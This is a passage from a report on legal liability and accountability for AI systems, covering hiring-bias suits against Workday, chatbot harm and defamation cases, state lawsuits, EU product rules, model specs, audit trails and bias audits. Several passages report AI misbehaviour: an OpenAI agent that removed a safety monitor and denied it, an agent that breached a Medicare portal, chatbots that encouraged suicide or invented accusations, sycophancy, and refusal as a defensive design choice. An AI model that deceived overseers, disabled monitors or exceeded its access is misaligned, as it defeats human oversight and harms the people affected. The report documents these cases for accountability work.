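The theory adds a responsible party without releasing the employer, which also addresses the worry that nobody takes responsibility when it is shared. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that employment lawyers and the commission still expect employers to check their vendors' tools for bias. But the theory depends on the wording of employment statutes, so it would not automatically help the loan applicant. It also does not settle whether a developer is responsible when a vendor uses its general-purpose model to rank CVs. Unlike a spreadsheet, the model takes part in the decision, but the employer delegated the work to the vendor and may not know who developed the model.

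Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. She allowed claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a group regardless of their purpose. She reasoned that 100 rejections across many employers were like one employer rejecting 100 similar applicants. That was enough to let the case continue, but it is weak statistical evidence, because one screening system might reject the same person 100 times for a reason unrelated to race, age or disability. Rejections of many different people would be stronger evidence.

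### The tools and the group claims

The main tool in the early rulings is Candidate Skills Match. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) reports Workday's description of the tool, which uses AI to extract skills from a job advertisement and an application and rate how well they match, with labels such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can turn it off. The court orders do not identify this or any other disputed tool as a language model, so the case helps explain how responsibility divides between companies but is not evidence of how language models behave.

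That order let Mobley invite other people to join his age claim. The group covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs since September 24, 2020, and whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. They qualify only if the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period and that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the size of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice.

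In June 2026 Lin let the plaintiffs, now four people, sue under California law as well. Workday had argued that the state's law did not protect people outside California who applied for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that the company could be liable because it allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also let a claim proceed that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools do not make hiring decisions and look only at qualifications.

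Workday also argued that its liability as an agent should depend on whether its customers were liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin disagreed in the same ruling, holding that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. In 2024 she had dismissed a claim that Workday aided discrimination by its customers, because Mobley had not identified an employer that discriminated. The direct theory doesn't require him to identify one.

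In July the court refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. By late September, BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs had asked to represent a class. Unlike the age group, which people must choose to join, a class can include people who have never heard of the case.

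Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises Workday's two responses, filed on November 10. One opposes grouping applicants into classes by race, sex, age and disability, which could include millions of people. Workday argues that the three disputed features came from two companies, that each customer configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. On this view, a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

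The other filing asks Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It also says the plaintiffs' accounts describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and almost 500 that had not. That comparison would weaken an individual's claim that the software caused a particular rejection. It cannot rule out discrimination, because rejections happen everywhere and the comparison does not show whether older applicants failed more often where the features were on.

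The records needed to decide whether Workday's tools discriminated are spread across the supply chain. Workday hosts the applications, but its contracts generally bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contained no ages. Judge Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages when identifying people to notify. Workday has also tested its tools for bias, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that another judge ruled in May 2026 that lawyer-client privilege protects the testing data. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated. Lin is due to hear arguments on both group claims on March 9, 2027.

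## How courts treat harm caused by a chatbot's answers

Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's rules, so the tribunal could treat the error like any other mistake on a company's website. Courts have less guidance when someone sues the developer of a general-purpose chatbot because its answers encouraged a suicide, delayed medical treatment or accused an innocent person of a crime. An American court may have to decide whether the chatbot is a product, a service or speech, whether the developer owed a duty of care to the person harmed, and whether the answer caused the harm. It may also have to decide whether the developer can rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what other people post.

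Which of these questions matter depends on the type of claim.

| Claim | What the claimant generally has to show |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The company had a duty of care, acted carelessly and so caused the harm |
| Strict product liability | The chatbot is a product, and a defect in it caused the harm, even if the company was careful |
| Defamation | The company published a false and damaging statement of fact about the claimant, and was at fault |
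| Consumer deception | The company misled people about what it was selling |

Few chatbot cases have ended in a judgment. A complaint contains only one side's allegations. If the company asks a judge to dismiss it, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would make a valid claim. A settlement ends the case without a decision, so it sets no precedent.

### A teenager's death and the Character.AI ruling

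Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. Setzer had become deeply attached to a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones* on the company's app, Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In the main ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead.

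The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the whole case. Many precedents supported this argument, since courts have repeatedly dismissed claims that a film, game or other work led a young person to suicide or murder, according to AEI, an American think tank. Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She said the company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why words put together by a language model express anything. She also cited Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions about content to a model.

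*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls this analysis cursory. FIRE has a point, because a reader's interest in a text need not depend on who or what wrote it. But classifying the output as speech would not end every case, because defamation and fraud also consist of words and the First Amendment does not fully protect them.

Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product for product liability claims about alleged defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. American courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, but a Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as one when a claim concerned its design. Garcia complained that Character.AI did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human mannerisms.

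An age check is easier to classify as a design feature than a chatbot's manner is, because the company could check ages without changing the model's text. Removing the stutters and the claims to be human would change the text, so a court would have to decide whether that text is a design feature or expression.

Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. Under Florida law, such a duty arises when someone creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it, and Garcia alleged that the company knew the risks when it released the app. In suicide cases, a duty can also arise from having custody of the person, but the company had no custody of her son.

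Conway also kept Google in the case, holding that it could be liable as the maker of a defective component and for assisting Character Technologies. The company's founders had developed language models at Google, and Garcia alleged that the app contained Google's model and ran on its computing services. A similar argument might apply to a developer whose model runs inside another vendor's product, although Garcia alleged that Google was much more closely involved than a company that only rents out a model.

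Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. No appeals court had reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning by then, because defendants usually cannot immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case. Other judges may follow the reasoning but do not have to.

### Whether Section 230 covers text a model wrote

Section 230 protects a company from a claim only if three conditions are met, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*. The company must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and someone else must have provided that information. The last condition is the hardest for a chatbot's developer to meet, because when ChatGPT makes up a false statement, the user has typed only a question, whereas a false statement posted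 on Facebook comes from the user.

Brown reports in *DOES SECTION 230 PROTECT AI* that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it does not protect a chatbot's own statements. According to Fortune (2025), Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 as a defence against Garcia, so Conway did not have to rule on it.

Two decisions from March 2026 come closer to an answer, although they concern advertising on Facebook. Both cases involved people who had lost money or had their likenesses used in a scheme to inflate the price of Chinese shares. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) compares them. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text, and Judge Richard Seeborg refused to apply Section 230. On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*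 under Section 230, where the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements.

Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* plaintiffs' case in June, because federal law bars state-law claims of this type over false statements that lead people to buy shares. The more convincingly the plaintiffs argued that Meta had helped write the false statements, the more clearly that bar applied.

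Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI when a company first asks for dismissal. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, goes further and writes that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. *Garcia* and *Bouck* do not justify so broad a claim, because nobody raised the defence in *Garcia* and the tool in *Bouck* wrote advertisements. A developer would have a better argument for the defence if its chatbot had copied a false sentence word for word from a website.

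### Suits over suicide, violence and medical advice

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods with him. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use.

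Many similar suits followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that one advocacy group and its partners had filed a dozen complaints in California before adding four more on October 14. California courts have combined many of them into one proceeding. Other companies face similar claims. In North Carolina, parents allege that their 13-year-old daughter discussed suicide for months with Google's AI on a school laptop, according to *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026).

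Plaintiffs have also sued over harms other than suicide. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that ChatGPT's wrong advice led him to put off care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. In another case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

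A claimant who establishes a duty of care must still show that the harm would probably not have happened without the chatbot's answers. People who confide in a chatbot about suicide are often already ill or in crisis. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, for example, the claimant had delusions before he shared them with ChatGPT. In the shooting case, the company can also argue that another person's crime broke the chain of causation between its answers and the death.

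Statistics showing that a chatbot increases harm may not help an individual claimant. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 vulnerable users would be harmed without a chatbot, and 15 are harmed with it. The chatbot caused five of the 15 injuries, so the chance that it caused any particular one is 5/15, or 33%. A court that requires a probability above 50% would reject all 15 claims. If the number harmed rose to 25, the chance would be 15/25, or 60%, and all 25 people could win, including the ten who would have been harmed anyway. Some American courts have reasoned this way about toxic chemicals.

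Chatbot cases have an advantage over those cases because the company usually has a transcript. A transcript in which someone says they will call a friend and the chatbot talks them out of it is much stronger evidence than an average, but it still cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

### When a chatbot invents an accusation

*Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that reached a judgment, raised other problems besides causation. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. It replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. The suit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false, and he did not publish it.

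AI Standard of Care, a website about liability for AI, treats an early order that let the case continue as a sign that AI companies cannot easily escape such claims. But in May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave several independent reasons:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned of its limits and Riehl did not believe the claim.
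- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. The company had worked to reduce errors and told users about them, and releasing a product that can make mistakes is not negligence in itself.
- Walters was a public figure, so he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk, and he had not.
- He admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

The decision does not bind other courts, and a different claimant could avoid most of these problems. A private person whose employer read and believed an invented accusation would have a real loss and would need to prove a lower degree of fault. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, made a claim closer to this when it sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI search summary falsely stated that the state had sued the company.

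The first reason in the *Walters* ruling is also weaker than it looks, because a warning on every answer does not help readers tell which answers are false. A developer that markets its chatbot as reliable may also find it harder to argue that nobody should believe what it outputs.

The activist Robby Starbuck also sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, but they settled in August 2025, so the court did not decide any of these questions.

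### The state attorneys general

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

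The states rely mainly on consumer-protection laws. They allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe and trustworthy while knowing that it encouraged suicide and violence, reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and humanlike to keep people using it, and collected children's data without proper consent. Montana adds a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values.

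State deception claims against OpenAI avoid some of the difficulties of private suits. Section 230 offers the company little protection because the disputed statements are its own marketing, and a state can generally seek penalties without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death. The state must still show that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading when the company made them.

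OpenAI says it has built protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, that many competitors lack. It wants the states to work on rules for the whole industry instead of one company. Levy (2026), in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to ‘cyberhacking agents’*, notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that this version is safer. In October Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, rated it an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline.

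Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 23. The suit relies on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the SCOPE Act, which protects children online, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). Klibanoff's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) reports that Paxton wants OpenAI to block minors from ChatGPT and to get approval for new models from an evaluator chosen by the court. OpenAI did not immediately respond. Klibanoff also reports that Paxton was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. That is a reason to look closely at Paxton's choice of defendant, but it doesn't affect whether the allegations are true.

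Texas is asking for $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026). The total would depend on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a violation, the penalty would be $1 billion.

Florida had already sued in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September. The allegations in all these suits are still unproven. The states' recent success against social media companies may explain the rush of lawsuits. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add protections for children. That agreement was also a settlement, so it does not establish that courts would accept the same arguments about chatbots.

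### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union answered one of the American questions in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which defines software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern earlier ones. A substantial update can count as a new product, so a developer could not keep a chatbot under the old rules indefinitely.

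A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

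- The company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

In cases involving complex technology, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and proving it remains excessively difficult despite the disclosed evidence. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also usually avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

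If a chatbot tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine and the user ends up in hospital, the injury qualifies as damage under the directive, as would a medically recognised psychological illness. The user might argue that the error was an obvious malfunction. But the directive's preamble states that information is not a product, so the developer could reply that the software worked and only the information was wrong. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot differs because its developer designed the system that produces the advice, but courts will have to decide whether that justifies a different outcome.

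The directive also excludes purely financial losses and discrimination. The loan applicant who was charged $3,000 after an assistant gave a false answer could not claim compensation under it, and neither could a job applicant whom a model rejected because of age.

EU countries must write these rules into national law by December 9, 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. A missed deadline matters to claimants because a person generally cannot sue a private company directly under a directive. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may still be unable to treat software as a product.

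A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault, including victims of discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's breach of duty led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It did so later that year, so claims based on fault still depend on national law. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that companies would face different rules in each country.

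### What liability could achieve, and at what cost

Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm that would otherwise cost them nothing. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and prevents five injuries, each causing $1 million in losses. If the company has to compensate every victim, the safeguard saves it a net $3 million. If only one victim in five can win, the safeguard saves $1 million in compensation but still costs $2 million, so a company concerned only with money would leave it out. State penalties could make up some of the difference.

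The other purpose is to compensate people who were hurt, which depends on the defendant being able to pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million opening bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high development costs, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* also mentions its legal problems. People with claims against a bankrupt company often recover only part of what it owes them, which strengthens the case for letting them also sue a larger supplier, as Conway allowed Garcia to do.

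Opponents reply that developers will protect themselves by making chatbots less useful. A company can be liable for one harmful answer about a medicine but gets no credit in court for 10,000 helpful ones, so refusing all such questions may be the cheapest policy. Refusals may also affect some users more than others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus refused to answer less educated non-native speakers more often than other users. Lawyers for Character.AI's developers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to MTSU.

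The strength of this objection depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care is not liable for the remaining errors. This protects useful products but leaves some victims uncompensated, as OpenAI's defence in *Walters* illustrates. Strict liability compensates more victims but gives companies more reason to be over-cautious. Under either rule, uncertainty about causation may let companies avoid paying for harm they caused or make them pay for harm they did not cause.

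The free-speech objection is strongest when a court would have to penalise a company because its chatbot discussed a subject at all. It is much weaker when the complaint is that the company failed to check users' ages or made false claims about safety.

### Proposals in the US Senate

In September 2025, Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee about chatbots that store enough information about a child to build a psychiatric profile. That month, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. People harmed by an AI system, and state and federal attorneys general, could sue its developer for a defective design or a failure to warn. Hawley had proposed a narrower bill in 2023 that would have excluded generative AI from Section 230 immunity. It would not have created a new right to sue, so claimants would still have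 needed a valid claim under another law.

Senators proposed broader measures in 2026. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft national AI law that would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Later that year, a bipartisan group called for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to stop cyberattacks by rogue agents. Holding users liable makes sense when they direct an agent to attack a target, but less so when they gave it an ordinary task and could not have foreseen an attack.

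Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children. The group wants Congress to impose a duty of care that includes testing chatbots for safety with minors and publishing the results. Such a statute could settle whether companies owe a duty of care, which Conway decided only for the facts Garcia alleged. The published results could also give families evidence of what a company knew, but families would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

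## What companies disclose and what outside audits can check

A family that sues a chatbot's developer can ask a court to order the company to hand over internal documents. Everyone else, including an employer or hospital deciding whether to buy a product, depends on what the developer publishes and what it lets outsiders examine.

### System cards and the Transparency Index

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model, its safeguards and the results of the company's own tests. Outsiders can check some of those results. The questions in BBQ, the bias benchmark that Anthropic still reports, are public, so a researcher with access to the model can rerun them. For tests that use private questions, or a version of the model without its safeguards, readers have to trust the developer's report. They also cannot see which tests the company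 ran but did not report.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes such documents as "curated and static". They typically cover one release, not later updates, and staff often compile them by hand from internal notes.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, gives AI developers one point for each of 100 items they disclose, such as where they got their training data. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave 13 companies an average of 41. IBM scored 95. Among the companies behind the best-known chatbots, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers had since changed many of the items and some of the companies.

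The index measures only disclosure. A company can earn a point by publishing a bad result, and a high score does not mean that the published figures are accurate or that the model is safe.

### Judging behaviour against a published rule

Some developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *SpecEval* that this went against OpenAI's own specification. Critics could therefore call it a fault without first settling how agreeable a chatbot should be.

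Some rules are much easier to check than others. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One OpenAI rule of the time said that a refusal should typically be a single sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. An auditor can check the length by counting sentences, and the researchers found the rule straightforward to evaluate.

Another rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and admit their lack of expertise. The researchers used other models as judges, which marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. Those instructions broke the rule's wording, even though they served its purpose because they could save a life.

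Ahmed and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, a model should follow its developer's rules as judged by the developer's own model. By this test, compliance averaged 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The models tested are now old.

OpenAI has since published its own compliance scores. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 test prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, the same model that did the grading. Researchers can rerun the prompts with a different grader, which makes these results easier to check than most results in a system card. But the prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests, and the overall score counts breaking a formatting rule as much as giving a dangerous answer.

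### What changed in October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the company also dropped most of its style rules and acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

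Outsiders can still recognise a flagrant breach. Under the revised Spec, the model should support human oversight and be honest. The week before the revised Spec was released, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, behaviour that plainly conflicts with the new text.

Ordinary requests are harder to judge. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention that possibility, but it must not treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. Suppose the model gives a one-line warning and then sends the email. One reviewer may think it respected the user's choice, while another may think it should have asked for confirmation. They can't settle this from the transcript, because it doesn't show what the user would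 have wanted after more thought.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they help little with hard cases. He also finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines, so the move towards judgement is a matter of degree.

Even the more detailed 2025 version left plenty of room for disagreement. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote requests that set two values against each other, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Three models from different companies then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Spec. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. The researchers report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance:

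kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

The judges agreed 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. They would therefore have agreed about 48% of the time by chance, since (0.70 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48) = 0.42. Their agreement was 22 percentage points above chance, less than half of the possible 52.

The way an auditor combines the judges' verdicts can also change the result, so an auditor could accurately report very different figures from the same verdicts. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, a majority of judges found all five models at fault 9.7% of the time. When an objection from any one judge was enough, the figure rose to 49.4%.

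The CPR example shows that more detailed rules would not necessarily solve this. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution that needs case law. If that comparison holds, outsiders would benefit most from published rulings on difficult real conversations, with the reasons for each ruling. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have little independent advice on how to write such documents.

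### Logs that expose tampering

An investigator needs to know which model was running and who approved it, as well as the rules it was supposed to follow. In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues proposed that organisations keep an audit trail, a dated record that lists technical changes and human decisions in one sequence.

Software automatically records technical events, including the start and end of training, test results, each deployment, changes to the product's instructions, and each time a safeguard blocks something. People record decisions, such as an approval, a waiver of a normal control, or a formal statement that the organisation has met a requirement. The record of each decision includes the name of the person responsible, the reasons and any limits.

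In one hypothetical example, a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. An audit trail would let the bank look up the model version, instructions and approvals in force on the day of the conversation, which staff would otherwise have to piece together from emails and several separate systems.

To expose tampering, the software gives each entry a fingerprint, or hash, calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. In a toy version, the software turns each entry into a number, adds it to three times the previous fingerprint and keeps the last two digits. The last column shows what happens if someone alters the waiver so that its number changes from 45 to 46.

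| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test completed | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Waiver approved | 45 | 81 | 82 |
| Model deployed | 30 | 73 | 76 |

The altered waiver no longer matches its stored fingerprint of 81. If the culprit changes that fingerprint to 82, the next entry no longer matches its own fingerprint either. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function for which nobody has a practical way to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

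Someone who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter chain that looks intact. To guard against this, the proposal includes options for each organisation to sign its entries and for the bank to store fingerprints with an outside timestamping service. A rewritten log would then no longer match the fingerprints held elsewhere.

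A developer that wants to keep its log private can publish a signed reference to an entry, along with the model version. This would help with silent updates, but only if the developer takes part, and the reference can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Ojewale and colleagues also stress that an audit trail establishes the order of events, not their causes.

### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

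Outsiders can learn from incident reports about failures they might never have discovered. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Researchers can study these cases and compare them with OpenAI's Model Spec, but they cannot tell how many similar cases the company missed or chose not to publish. They also cannot infer much about risk from the number of incidents without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. A competitor that has published nothing may have had more incidents.

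When a company chooses when to disclose an incident, those affected can go months without knowing about it. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government received no notice until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Publication months later helps researchers, but the operator of a breached system needs to know quickly, even when little harm results, because it may have to close the gap and find out whose records were exposed.

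### The bias audit in New York City

Outside audits are supposed to reduce reliance on what companies say about themselves. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

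The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. Suppose a tool advances 30% of men and 20% of women. The ratio for women is

20%/30% = 0.67.

American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign, so 0.67 would normally prompt further investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the employer may be liable under ordinary discrimination law.

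The ratio also does not show the number of applicants. If the tool advanced 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. With 1,000 of each at the same rates, chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a million.

Pooling data from several employers can also hide bias, and the city's rules allow it in some circumstances. If one employer's version of a tool advances 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another's advances 20 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, each has an impact ratio of 0.67. Together they advance 50 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women, so the published ratio is 1.

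The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, even though the hiring experiments found that language models disadvantaged candidates on both.

### Who complied

Few employers have published an audit report or a notice to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, under a narrow definition, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer that says its recruiters make their own decisions can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders cannot check whether that is right.

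The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied heavily on complaints but had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

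A complaint system works poorly for this problem because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, and they cannot infer selection rates from a single rejection.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

An audit under Local Law 144 is valid for a year, but the model behind a product may change several times in that time. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes affect test scores. They tested three successive releases from each of four families of downloadable models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), using the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, bias and safety.

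Scores moved by an average of 8 percentage points from one release to the next. If the models had stayed equally good, random variation in the answers would have changed them by about 2.2 points. Of the 40 changes, 19 were for the worse, so a buyer could not assume that the newer release was safer.

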